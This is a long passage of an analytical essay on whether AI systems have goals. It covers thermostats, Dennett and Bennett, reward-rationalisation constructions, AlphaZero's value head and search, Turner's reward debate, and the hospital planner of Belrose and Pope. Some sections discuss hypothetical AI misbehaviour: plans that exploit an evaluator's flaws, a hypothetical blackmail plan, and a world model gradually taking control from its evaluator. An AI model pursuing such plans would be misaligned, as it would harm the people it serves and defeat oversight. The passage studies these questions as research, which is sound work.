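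Language models may have some of what they need to compute scores in this way. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) found that models store relationships mainly as links between pairs of things and combine them when a question requires it. These links resemble the computing agent's one-step links more than a successor representation, although they don't involve values.

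A language model's behaviour in a devaluation test is still hard to interpret. If the model keeps choosing the worthless outcome, it may just be bad at the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for behavioural tests in general. If the model behaves exactly as a person would, it may be extrapolating from descriptions of human behaviour in its training text.

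Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose combining the test with a change to the network's internals. Experimenters would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, make an outcome worthless, and test both copies without feedback. If an agent kept choosing the worthless outcome, they would check whether it still had a record of which response earned which outcome, then silence the pathway that links cues directly to responses. If the agent then stopped choosing that outcome, a habit had been overriding an intact record. If it continued, the more likely fault is a weak record of what each response earns. Silencing the pathway is possible only in a network where researchers can distinguish it from the pathway that uses the record of outcomes.

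## Thermostats, setpoints and the worry that everything has a goal

Unlike a bare critic, a household thermostat adapts at once when its standard changes. If someone turns the dial from 68°F to 72°F in a room at 70°F, the furnace comes on without any retraining. Judged by whether the standard is kept separate from the rest of the machinery, a thermostat is closer to having a goal than a superhuman chess program is.

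If internal evaluators count as goals, then thermostats seem to have goals, and many people would take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. A sceptic will add that, with a little ingenuity, the same can be said of everything else. These are separate objections, and the second is easier to answer.

### Setpoint, sensor, comparator, actuator

The setpoint is the temperature on the dial, and the sensor measures the temperature of the room. The comparator subtracts the room temperature from the setpoint to get the error, and the actuator, here a switch connected to the furnace, responds to that error. With the setpoint at 68 and the room at 65, the error is 3 degrees and the switch closes, turning the furnace on. When the room reaches 68, the error is zero and the switch opens, turning the furnace off.

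The thermostat's error scores the room's current temperature against the setpoint, which anyone can change without touching the other parts. The setpoint is a simple version of the "goal slot" that Carlsmith doubted real AI systems would have. The error differs from a value function because it contains no forecast. At the same cold temperature, a value function would score the room higher with the furnace running than with it off, whereas the thermostat's error would be the same.

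The philosopher Fred Dretske described the thermostat in similar terms, as *Dretske and the causality of reasons* recounts. The indicator that registers the room's temperature plays the part of a belief, and the desired temperature plays the part of a desire. The indicator turns the furnace on only if the room is colder than the desired temperature.

The idea that this kind of control amounts to purpose goes back to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They argued that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal that keep correcting the error. Their example was a target-seeking torpedo. They also compared a machine that overcorrects, swinging further and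 further from its target, with a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines have purposes. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final state, and a gun can fire at random. But they set internal structure aside and counted behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which they admitted was vague. Taylor criticised these criteria, and Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that he seemed to object to almost everything in the essay.

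### Dennett's thermostat and his lectern

The phrase "may be interpreted" is too permissive, because a determined interpreter can find a goal anywhere. Dennett (1981) addresses this problem in *True Believers*, because he holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. A lectern seems to meet this standard. If we assume that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put.

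Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds nothing, because we already knew it would stay where it was and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. But with people, animals and chess computers, this strategy yields predictions that are often impractical to get any other way.

Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but argues that these beliefs have little content. The thermostat has no concept of heat, and with different connections the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and its states become more definitely about heat. Dennett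 thinks there is "no magic moment" at which real representation begins.

### Two recipes for giving anything a goal

Dennett's reply to the lectern is convincing, but the worry also has two mathematical versions.

Any system that always does the same thing in the same state has an optimal policy for some reward function. One such function gives 1 whenever the system does what it would do anyway, and 0 otherwise, so the system gets the maximum reward at every step. In a task that never ends, with γ at 0.9, the system's usual action has a Q-value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Any other action has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the system misses one reward and then goes back to its usual behavior. The same construction works for a lectern, for a thermostat, and for a faulty thermostat that heats only rooms that are already hot.

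The other recipe covers systems that behave partly at random. Write π(a|s) for the probability that a system takes action a in state s. If every action has some probability, one can always find scores that satisfy

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ

where log is the natural logarithm and τ (tau) is a positive number that sets how much randomness there is for a given difference in scores. The proof is short: choose any V and any τ, then define Q(s,a) as V(s) + τ log π(a|s). Because the probabilities add up to 1, V has to equal τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), which is the average Q-value plus a bonus for randomness. It is therefore not quite the V of the ordinary Bellman equation, which has no such bonus.

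Suppose a machine draws a ball from an urn with eight red balls and two blue ones, puts it back, and moves left for red and right for blue. It moves left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. If we score each move as V + τ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the move's probability, then with τ = 1 the scores are −0.22 and −1.61 when V is 0, and 4.78 and 3.39 when V is 5. The difference is ln 4, or about 1.39, in both cases, and it doubles to 2.77 when τ = 2. The machine behaves identically whichever values we choose, and nothing inside it computes any of these numbers. We can also construct a reward that matches the scores by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. If V is 0 everywhere, that value is 0, so the reward is just τ log π(a|s), which is higher for the move the machine is already more likely to make.

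This matters when inferring goals from behaviour, because the calculation that recovers an agent's Q-values from its errors also produces Q-values for the urn.

Some systems do compute numbers like these. The last layer of a language model outputs a number for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities in this way. In a model trained only to predict text, the numbers reflect how likely each token is, and there is no further reason to think that they measure how good it is. This is a better objection than saying that nothing inside computes the scores, because the numbers exist and affect the output.

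Both recipes start from a system's behaviour and work backwards to a reward that makes it optimal. They refute the idea that a system has a goal whenever such a reward exists, but not goal realism, which requires an internal state that explains the behaviour. Neither recipe supplies one. The thermostat is a harder case for realists because it does have such a state.

### Testing the remedies

Several conditions might separate real goals from trivial ones. The table applies five of them to a thermostat, to a lookup table that lists one action for each state and nothing else, and to a value head, the part of a network like AlphaZero's that outputs v.

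| Condition | Thermostat | Lookup table | Value head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separable state carries an evaluation | Yes | No | Yes |
| The evaluation affects behaviour | Yes | There isn't one | Only if something uses it |
| The state can be in error | Yes, by its designer's standard | Yes, if training chose the actions | Yes |
| Several means lead to one end | No | Yes, if it is large and competent | Only as part of a larger program |
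| A goal is the shorter description | About equal | Yes, if it is large and competent | Only as part of a larger program |

A lookup table for the six-square game needs four rows, each giving the move "right". The rows don't record what any square is worth, and sending the token to the small prize from every square requires changing all four. The value head does produce an evaluation, but the standard it uses is spread across the network's weights, so it has no equivalent of the thermostat's dial.

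The evaluation must affect behaviour as well as be separable. Otherwise the lookup table would qualify if someone attached a screen that showed a value for each square, even though the table would play as before. This requirement also excludes some value heads, such as a critic that engineers discard after training. A critic's scores can even conflict with what the policy does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a critic that gave its highest scores beside a wall that the policy went straight through.

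Many philosophers also require that a state be able to misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows why this requirement is hard to meet. Suppose a mental state represents whatever causes it, and a small fox causes Joan to think "cat". Then her thought must have meant "cat or small fox", and she made no mistake. The goals that the two recipes produce also rule out error. A system can't fail to earn a reward that is given for whatever it does, and scores calculated from its action probabilities can't be wrong about those probabilities.

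Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, because things sometimes fail to perform their functions. A thermostat's sensor gets its function from an engineer's intentions, so it is a poor example for a theory meant to explain where such intentions come from. Learning is a more promising source of functions. In the philosopher Stich's summary of Dretske's account, conditioning connects an internal state to a movement because the state indicates something, and indicating that thing then becomes the state's function. By analogy, training adjusted AlphaZero's v until it tracked the results of games, so v plausibly has the function of indicating the result. A v of 0.8 in a position certain to be drawn would then be an error.

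It is less clear what v has the function of indicating. Dretske's example was a kind of ocean bacterium with internal magnets that guide it down to low-oxygen water. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims up and dies. Perhaps its magnets misrepresented where the low-oxygen water was, or perhaps they correctly indicated the local magnetic north. Similarly, v might indicate who will win, or only the features of the board that correlated with winning during training.

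Ruth Millikan's theory gives a more definite answer because it also covers the system that uses the representation. A frog's signal for a small dark moving object is about food, she argues, because snapping at such objects helped the frog's ancestors only when they were food. A similar argument suggests that v is about winning, because v helps AlphaZero's search only to the extent that high scores go with good chances of winning. This fits her theory only loosely, because she requires that natural selection or learning adapted the system that produces the representation and the system that uses it to each other, and AlphaZero's programmers wrote the search themselves.

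A lookup table can also be wrong. If training selected its rows because they led to the prize, a row that sends the token the wrong way has failed at its function. Requiring that error be possible therefore rules out the recipes' goals, but a system can meet that requirement without evaluating anything.

### Several means to one end

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a condition that the thermostat clearly fails. An animal looking for food may run, dig, swim or keep still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. No mechanical rule covers just these episodes, but they are united as ways of getting food. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argues that this kind of unity justifies talk of beliefs and desires. The thermostat follows a simple mechanical rule, closing its switch at 66 degrees and opening it at 70. This rule covers everything the thermostat does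 without mentioning 68 as a goal, so Bennett thinks the description in terms of a goal is false.

Another philosopher, Christopher Peacocke, objected that on this view a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be acting on beliefs and desires. Bennett accepts that conclusion for a creature that also responds to only one kind of stimulus. He thinks most people would agree, and would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they learned that a single simple mechanism moved a chameleon's tongue whenever a fly came near.

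Bennett's condition concerns behaviour, so a large enough lookup table can satisfy it. Such a table could guide a robot to a charging point from anywhere in a city, by stairs, lifts and bridges, even when some of these are closed. The robot's movements would have little in common except their destination, yet the table contains no evaluation. A goal realist should therefore treat the use of several means to one end as good evidence of a goal, but not as what constitutes a goal.

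### Agents and devices

Another way to rule out trivial goals is to ask whether a goal describes a system's behaviour more economically than a set of reactions does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an agent by a reward function, together with the assumption that the agent usually picks the best action for it. Each description gets a starting weight, which in the ideal version halves for every extra bit needed to write it down. One then works out how probable the observed behaviour is under the weighted mixture of all devices and under the weighted mixture of all agents. If agent and device start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

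P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Describing a system as an agent rewarded for whatever it does is no simpler than describing its behavior directly, because specifying the reward requires specifying the whole policy. This removes most of the support that such rewards give to the worry that everything has a goal. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" and the rule "if the room is colder than the set temperature, start heating" are about equally simple.

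The answer still depends on how one measures simplicity. An agent's description states only the reward and leaves the best actions to be worked out, so planning adds nothing to its length. Orseau and colleagues warn that under one weighting, which also penalises devices for computing time, everything may look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of the reward function twice. This may work, but the change is made to avoid that result and gives no independent reason to think the result is false.

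They tested a simplified version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead, and an agent could aim only for one of the balloons. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the probability of each path, so lower is better, and a number lower by 1 means that the path is about 2.7 times as probable.

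| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path to the balloon favours the agent description over the device description by more than 900 to 1. The random path fits both badly. The result can also depend on which goals one considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It scored 30.3 as an agent that could change its goal, 64.5 as a device, and 92.1 as an agent that couldn't change its goal. Following walls might also look more agent-like if "stay near walls" were on the list of goals.

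Langosco and colleagues used the measure to distinguish a system that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that no longer works. They started with a policy that solves a maze whose start and goal never move, and its path had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. They then considered three ways such a policy might behave when the start or goal moved. One version went to where the goal used to be and another found the goal wherever it was, and both also scored 0.9999. The third had memorised the route, got stuck when its starting point changed, and scored 0.0674.

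In the original maze, however, the version that had memorised the route would have taken the same path as the others, so it would also have scored 0.9999. A high score therefore means little unless the system has faced varied situations. Langosco and colleagues add that sensible starting weights for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

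The measure also ignores what is inside the system. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which plays well even without search. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of weights, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A lookup table that made the same moves would get the same score. The measure suits a goal reductionist, who needs only a reason to prefer some summaries of behaviour to others. A realist would still have to find the evaluation inside the system and show that it affects what the system does.

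### Degrees or a threshold

One response to the thermostat is to accept that it has a goal, but only a minimal one. This is roughly Dennett's view, and it fits a measure that gives a probability rather than a yes or no. The alternative is to set a threshold. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, combines the two. He agrees that the unity of behaviour comes in degrees, but says some things can "fall right off the bottom end of the scale", and he thinks thermostats do.

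Another possible threshold is that only systems that weigh alternatives have goals. Dretske compared a thermostat that turns on a furnace to a duke who stands up when the queen enters. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that a thermostat can't consider whether to act. This threshold would exclude thermostats, and it comes close to the claim that a goal requires search.

Any threshold will separate some very similar cases. If an evaluation counts as a goal only when learning gave it its function, an engineer's thermostat has no goal, but a small network that learned to do the same thing from rewards for comfort has one, even if the two circuits are identical. Dretske and Millikan could accept this, because they think a thing's function depends on its history. But that history makes no difference to what either circuit will do next, so it is a strange criterion if we attribute goals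 in order to predict behaviour.

It seems better to treat having a goal as a matter of degree, but to require that the system contain an evaluation that affects what it does. This excludes the lectern, the urn and the lookup table. The thermostat still counts, but little follows from its having a goal. If the furnace runs out of fuel, the switch stays closed and the house gets cold, whereas Dennett's improved thermostat would buy more fuel. The worry about scheming concerns systems that, like the improved thermostat, find new means to their ends. A network with an internal evaluator could resemble either thermostat.

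## AlphaZero and other systems that propose plans and score them

When a chess opponent blocks one route to a win, AlphaZero finds another by proposing moves and scoring the positions they lead to. Other systems can work the same way, with a language model writing the proposals. The score seems the most likely part of such a system to represent its goal, but this depends largely on how much the score changes what the proposer would have done by itself.

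### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero has a single neural network, which passes a chess position through many shared layers and then through two small sets of final layers, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, called its prior. The value head gives v, the estimate of the game's result. Training either head also adjusts the shared layers, which changes the input to the other head.

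A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to look ahead. It builds a tree of positions connected by moves, with the current position at the root, and explores it in a series of visits. Each visit has three steps:

1. Starting from the root, the program picks one move after another until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. It adds this position and runs the network on it to get v and the priors for the next moves. If the game is over there, it uses the actual result instead of v.
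3. It passes this number back up the path and includes it in the running average for every move along the way. The sign flips from one move to the next, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The rule for picking moves in the first step goes by the name PUCT. Web Directions' *Eric Jang*, a summary of an interview about rebuilding AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, describes it as a move's average value plus a bonus for exploring. The program picks the move with the highest

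Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

where Q is the move's average score so far, P is its prior, n is the number of visits it has had, N is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the program has made ten visits. Nine went to move A, which has a prior of 0.7 and an average score of 0.1. One went to move B, which has a prior of 0.1 but scored 0.5. Twenty other moves each have a prior of 0.01 and no visits, and their Q counts as 0.

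| Move | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.5 × 0.7 × √10 / 10 = 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 × 0.1 × √10 / 2 = 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Each of the others | 0 | 1.5 × 0.01 × √10 / 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 |

The next visit goes to B, so the score has outweighed the prior. If B's score stays at 0.5, B gets ten visits in a row before A's bonus grows large enough for A to get another. AlphaZero made 800 visits per move in training. If neither score changed, about 91% of those visits would go to B and 9% to A, even though the network initially gave B a probability of 10% and A 70%. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits.

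DeepMind started with random weights and had the program play against itself. For every position in a game, the program recorded each move's share of the visits, π, and the final result for the player to move, z. Training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here p(a) is the probability that the policy head gives to move a, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The first term pulls v towards the result. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, it is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term pulls the policy head towards the search's choices. In the example it starts at about 2.13, and it would fall to 0.30 if the network learned to give B 91% and A 9% straight away. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

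The blog post *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research* explains why training on the search's results works better than reinforcing every move of a won game. A game can have hundreds of moves, and perhaps only one decided it, but the search provides a training target for every position. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode on AlphaGo makes the same contrast with simple reinforcement learning for language models, which has to identify which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer.

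### Reversing the rule for winning

The goal of winning could be in the rule that scores finished games, in the value head, or in the program as a whole. To see what each part contributes, suppose a programmer reverses the rule, so that giving checkmate counts as −1 and being checkmated counts as 1, but doesn't retrain the network.

AlphaZero would open the game much as before. Almost none of the lines it searches from the starting position reach the end of the game, so nearly all the scores come from the value head, which still gives high scores to positions that used to lead to wins. Its play would change near the end. Suppose the program is a queen up and can give checkmate at once. Checkmate now scores −1, while a quiet move leads to a position that the value head still scores at 0.98. The program makes the quiet move, and does the same on the next turn, so it doesn't finish the game.

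Reversing the value head's output instead would have the opposite effect:

| What the programmer reverses | Early in the game | With checkmate in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plays for an advantage | Gives checkmate |
| The results of finished games | Plays for an advantage | Avoids giving checkmate |
| The value head's output | Plays for a disadvantage | Gives checkmate |
| Both | Plays for a disadvantage | Tries to be checkmated |

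The policy head would still propose ordinary good moves in all four cases, so a program playing for a disadvantage would do it clumsily, especially with few visits.

The whole program is therefore the best candidate for having the goal of winning. The value head supplies most of the direction early in the game, the rule for scoring finished games takes over as the search comes within reach of the end, and the search uses both to choose moves. A goal realist can point to internal states that explain the play at each stage. But the program has no single goal slot. "The program wants to win" covers both the value head's estimates and the scoring rule, which agree only because training fitted the first to the second, and a reductionist could reasonably call the phrase a summary.

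### Is the network only a cache of the search?

The same division of labour is behind a dispute about whether reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward. Turner (2024) argues in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that it generally doesn't. Turner writes that in the most useful modern methods, reward is a tool for controlling how strongly each training step changes the network. This doesn't require the trained network to seek reward. In an earlier post, quoted in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, Turner describes reward as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network".

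In the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a commenter objected that some systems do maximise reward directly. The commenter distinguished direct optimisation, which looks for the best option afresh each time, from amortised optimisation, which relies on shortcuts learned from earlier problems. AlphaGo and its successors combine the two, because a tree search does the direct part and a network trained on its results does the amortised part. Turner replied that a planning system counts as "reward-driven" only if most of its optimisation comes from the direct part. By that test AlphaZero fails, Turner argued, since it was still extremely good without the tree search. (Whether such a network looks ahead internally is a separate question.)

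In another exchange, Turner argued that training an evaluator on a reward signal doesn't make the whole system care about that signal. The system might instead care about something that went along with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. A critic replied that the system does care about reward, and that the network is just a cache, or stored copy, of what the search would find. Given enough visits, the search reaches the end of every line, and the true results replace the network's estimates, including any errors in v. The critic added that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind, as a program should if it cares about winning and not about the margin.

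The critic is right about the limit, but 800 visits are far too few to reach it in chess. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) warn that even superhuman play need not be perfect, and study the gap in Connect Four and Chomp, where they can check moves against perfect play. The examples of safe and risky play are also weaker evidence than they look. In the middle of a game the search seldom reaches a final result, so a preference for safe wins must come largely from the value head. Training on wins and losses, with no credit for the margin, would produce that preference.

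If the network is a cache, it can also go out of date, as happens when the programmer reverses the rule for winning. A frozen AlphaZero keeps following its old evaluations, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever, which supports Turner. If self-play training resumes, the reversed results retrain the value head and the program learns to play the reversed game, which supports the critic. So Turner and the critic are partly describing different systems, one with fixed weights and one that is still learning. Turner's description seems better for predicting what a deployed program will do next, and the critic's for predicting how more training will change it.

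Some of the disagreement is about the word "reward". In chess, the reward is the result of the game, so pursuing reward and pursuing wins lead to the same moves. They would differ only if the program could change the recorded reward without winning, for example by editing a file. AlphaZero's search considers only chess moves, so there is no fact about whether it would prefer to edit the file.

### What the value head responds to

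Researchers can partly check Turner's suggestion that a network might pursue captures instead of wins. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts, from simple ones such as whether a player has a passed pawn to a full evaluation of the position. They took many of the concepts from the evaluation functions of existing chess programs, so they could label huge numbers of positions automatically. They trained a linear probe for each concept at each stage of the network, and repeated this with copies of the network saved at many points in training.

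The probes recovered many concepts from the network's activations more accurately than from the board input alone. This partly addresses the worry that the probes might be computing the concepts entirely by themselves. The match with the human concepts was incomplete, though, so the network's knowledge isn't simply a copy of them. Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing quickly. They developed very similarly in a second training run.

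McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict v from sets of these concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, meaning which pieces each side has. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only relatively late. The standard of evaluation changed even though the reward was always the result of the game. An early AlphaZero might fairly be described as a program that steers towards having more pieces, much as Turner suggests, but that description fits the later one less well.

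McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation, so the results do not establish whether v depends on king safety. If it does, king safety may still matter only as a means to winning, as one would expect of a good player.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the ideas behind whole sequences of AlphaZero's moves. They used both the network and the search tree, because each plays a different role in choosing a move. They searched for directions in the network's activations that corresponded to AlphaZero's plans, and kept those that seemed new to human chess and that another network could learn from examples. In one position, most players would capture on the edge of the board with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying such examples, four top grandmasters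 got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

Schut and colleagues describe each plan as having the same terminal goal, the best possible result, and local goals that depend on the position, such as winning a particular piece. They assumed the terminal goal from the start, whereas the local goals are partly a discovery. That assumption is sensible given how DeepMind trained AlphaZero, but the experiment with the grandmasters would have come out the same if AlphaZero slightly valued an extra queen for its own sake.

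### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope think we would learn little about a system's goals from finding an explicit score inside it, even if the system also searched. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they imagine software that plans operations for a hospital. A language model writes N possible plans. A classifier, trained on past plans, estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the software picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

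Belrose and Pope argue that this system's behaviour depends on both the language model and the inner score, so they disagree that its goal is to avoid lawsuits. If the language model writes ordinary plans for surgery, the system will choose a careful, ordinary one. They compare the inner score to a Bayesian update on the language model's prior, because it shifts the odds among plans the model was already likely to write.

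As N grows very large, they expect the system to find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than plans to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery. A classifier trained on hospital records responds to simple features of plans, so mentions of cleaning and checking would lower the estimated risk of a lawsuit more than a clever plot would. They concede that a real inner optimiser would probably be more complicated than one round of random sampling, but they think it would still use scores to select among internal computations.

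### How far can selection move a proposer?

The first part of the argument holds up well for small N, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the language model writes a certain plan with probability p. The software can't choose the plan unless it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is never more than Np. Choosing the best of N samples can therefore make a plan at most N times as likely as it was before, however much the classifier favours it. The same limit applies to any group of plans, such as all those that involve blackmail.

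Here is the most that selection could do for a plan that the language model writes once in a million attempts, if the classifier prefers it to every other plan:

| Number of samples | Chance that the software chooses the plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The comparison with a Bayesian update is also close to exact. If no two plans tie, selection multiplies a plan's probability by Nu^(N−1), where N is the number of samples and u is the fraction of the language model's output that the classifier ranks below that plan. With ten samples, the best plans become ten times as likely, a plan better than 90% of the others becomes about 3.9 times as likely, and the median plan becomes about one-fiftieth as likely.

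The score can still be important when treated as an update, because a strong update can overwhelm any nonzero prior. In the last row of the table, the language model hardly matters as long as it can write the plan at all. Whether N is ever that large is a practical question, and sampling ten million complete plans for each operation would take far too much computation.

One way to get the same effect with much less computation is to search step by step. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the language model proposes the right one a tenth of the time at each step. It then writes the whole plan only once in ten billion attempts, so a batch of 500 complete plans has about a 1 in 20 million chance of including it. If the software can also score unfinished plans, it can draw 50 samples of the first step, keep the best, draw 50 of the second, and so on. This also takes 500 samples, but it finds the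 whole plan about 95% of the time. The limit of N still applies to each step, but the factors multiply over the ten steps.

This works only if the scores for unfinished plans are good, so the software needs something like a value function, which AlphaZero has. Its search goes deeper with more visits, and even a tree search that starts with random moves and no trained network converges on the best move if it runs long enough. In a debate about the hospital planner, a commenter suggested that a planner with a good model of the world could do radical new things that make sense, whereas a filtered language model breaks down when selection is too strong.

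A defender of Belrose and Pope can answer that computing time costs money, so people will run only as much search as they need for good performance. That's true, but good performance here means a good score, so people will have a reason to pay for more search if it keeps finding plans that score much better.

The other low-compute method is to train the proposer on the scores. Suppose engineers pick the best of ten plans many times over, train the language model until it reproduces the selected plans in the same proportions, and repeat with the new model. Each round can make a favoured plan up to ten times as likely. After seven rounds, the one-in-a-million plan would have the same 99.995% chance as with ten million samples. This is idealised, because the first round needs enough data for the rare plan to turn up, but AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in roughly this way,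 by training its proposer on the results of its own search.

Belrose and Pope anticipate some of this. They note that reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and that this too amounts to Bayesian inference. With such a penalty, the best policy gives each plan a probability proportional to

p × exp(r/β)

where r is the plan's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose our one-in-a-million plan earns 1 more than every other plan. With β at 0.1, its probability rises to about 2%. With β at 0.05, it rises to 99.8%. The same formula describes a system that mostly follows its prior and one that mostly follows its score, and an engineer can turn one into the other by halving a number.

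The hospital planner is a good counterexample to the claim that an internal score always amounts to the system's goal. When N is 1, the score has no effect, and when N is 10, the language model still determines most of what happens. The planner is a poor model of AlphaZero, or of any system whose proposer has learned from the scores. One can say that the planner has a preference among the few plans the language model proposes. People are often in that position too. Someone can want a good dinner and still choose only among the three restaurants that come to mind.

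If the software ends up ordering endless cleaning when N is very large, Belrose and Pope are right that it isn't trying to avoid lawsuits in any ordinary sense. But it is doing exactly what gets the best score. The score therefore still seems relevant to the system's goal, but it seems to measure something other than what its label says.

The original argument may still be right that the extremes of such a classifier would be silly and not cunning, but that depends on how the classifier gets its training data. The hospital's classifier learned from old records and has no data on the results of the strange plans it scores highly. AlphaZero's value head trains on positions that its own search led to, so further games tend to correct its errors. If the hospital retrained its classifier on what happened after each plan, untreated patients would soon start suing, and the classifier would learn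 to rate endless cleaning as risky. Repeated correction makes an evaluator harder to exploit by accident. It also makes the plans with the best scores more likely to work in the real world, which makes the original argument much less reassuring.

### When the proposer knows more than the evaluator

In the hospital example, which plan wins makes no difference to the language model. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on AI that would combine a planner, a world model and a critic, describes a closer relation between proposer and evaluator in the mind. In his account, a thought generator, which contains the person's model of the world, produces thoughts, including plans, and a value function scores each one as good or bad. Good thoughts persist and can lead to action, while other thoughts replace the bad ones.

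Byrnes describes the value function as roughly a big table that assigns good or bad "vibes" to the pieces of a thought and adds them up. For example, a tired person might think of getting up to eat some candy. If eating candy is worth 3 and standing up is worth −2, the total is 1 and the person gets up. If the person is more tired and standing up is worth −4, the total is −1 and the person drops the thought. Past rewards set these numbers through something like the temporal-difference learning that trains a critic. The value function steers the thought generator by favouring some thoughts over others, but only the generator models what candy and tiredness are.

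Byrnes also distinguishes the value function from a person's beliefs about their own values. The thought generator may build a model of the value function, as it does of anything else that matters, but that model is separate from the value function, just as a mental image of an arm is separate from the arm. This would explain how people can knowingly act against what they believe their values are. It also means that an AI's sincere description of its goals might come from its world model and be wrong about the evaluator that steers it.

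In an exchange with Byrnes, a commenter worried that a clever thought generator could take control from a simple value function. The generator might contain a planner with its own aims, which would propose bad plans that the value function scores highly. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely, because training a component to model the world means searching among plausible world models, which is an inefficient way to find a complete planning agent. Byrnes is much more worried that the planner and critic will both work as designed and still produce a plan that kills people.

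The commenter also described how control could shift more gradually. Asking "what are my goals here?" often leads to better plans, so the value function learns to score that thought highly. The generator then predicts how well each plan would achieve those goals. These predictions are often better than the value function's own estimates, so over time the value function learns to match them. Its scores still decide which plan is chosen, but they now mostly follow the generator's predictions, so the plans are shaped by the goals the generator attributes to the agent.

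Byrnes replied that thoughts about one's goals get their value from the history of rewards, as any other thoughts do. If deferring to the generator led to less reward, the value function would learn to stop deferring. That seems right where rewards keep arriving, but it offers less protection in new situations, where the generator's representation of the agent's goals could go wrong before any reward corrected it. A researcher who examined such an agent's value function would find that it assigns high value to thoughts of the form "this will achieve my goals", and would have to search the world model to find out what those goals were.

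## Look-ahead inside chess networks

Turner argued that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its tree search. A network without search might play well because it recognises patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. Or it might compute future moves within its layers, in which case it could also be scoring those moves and choosing between them.

### One pass and no tree

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. It normally combines a neural network with a tree search, but researchers can remove the search and play the move to which the network gives the highest probability. A bot that did this earned ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

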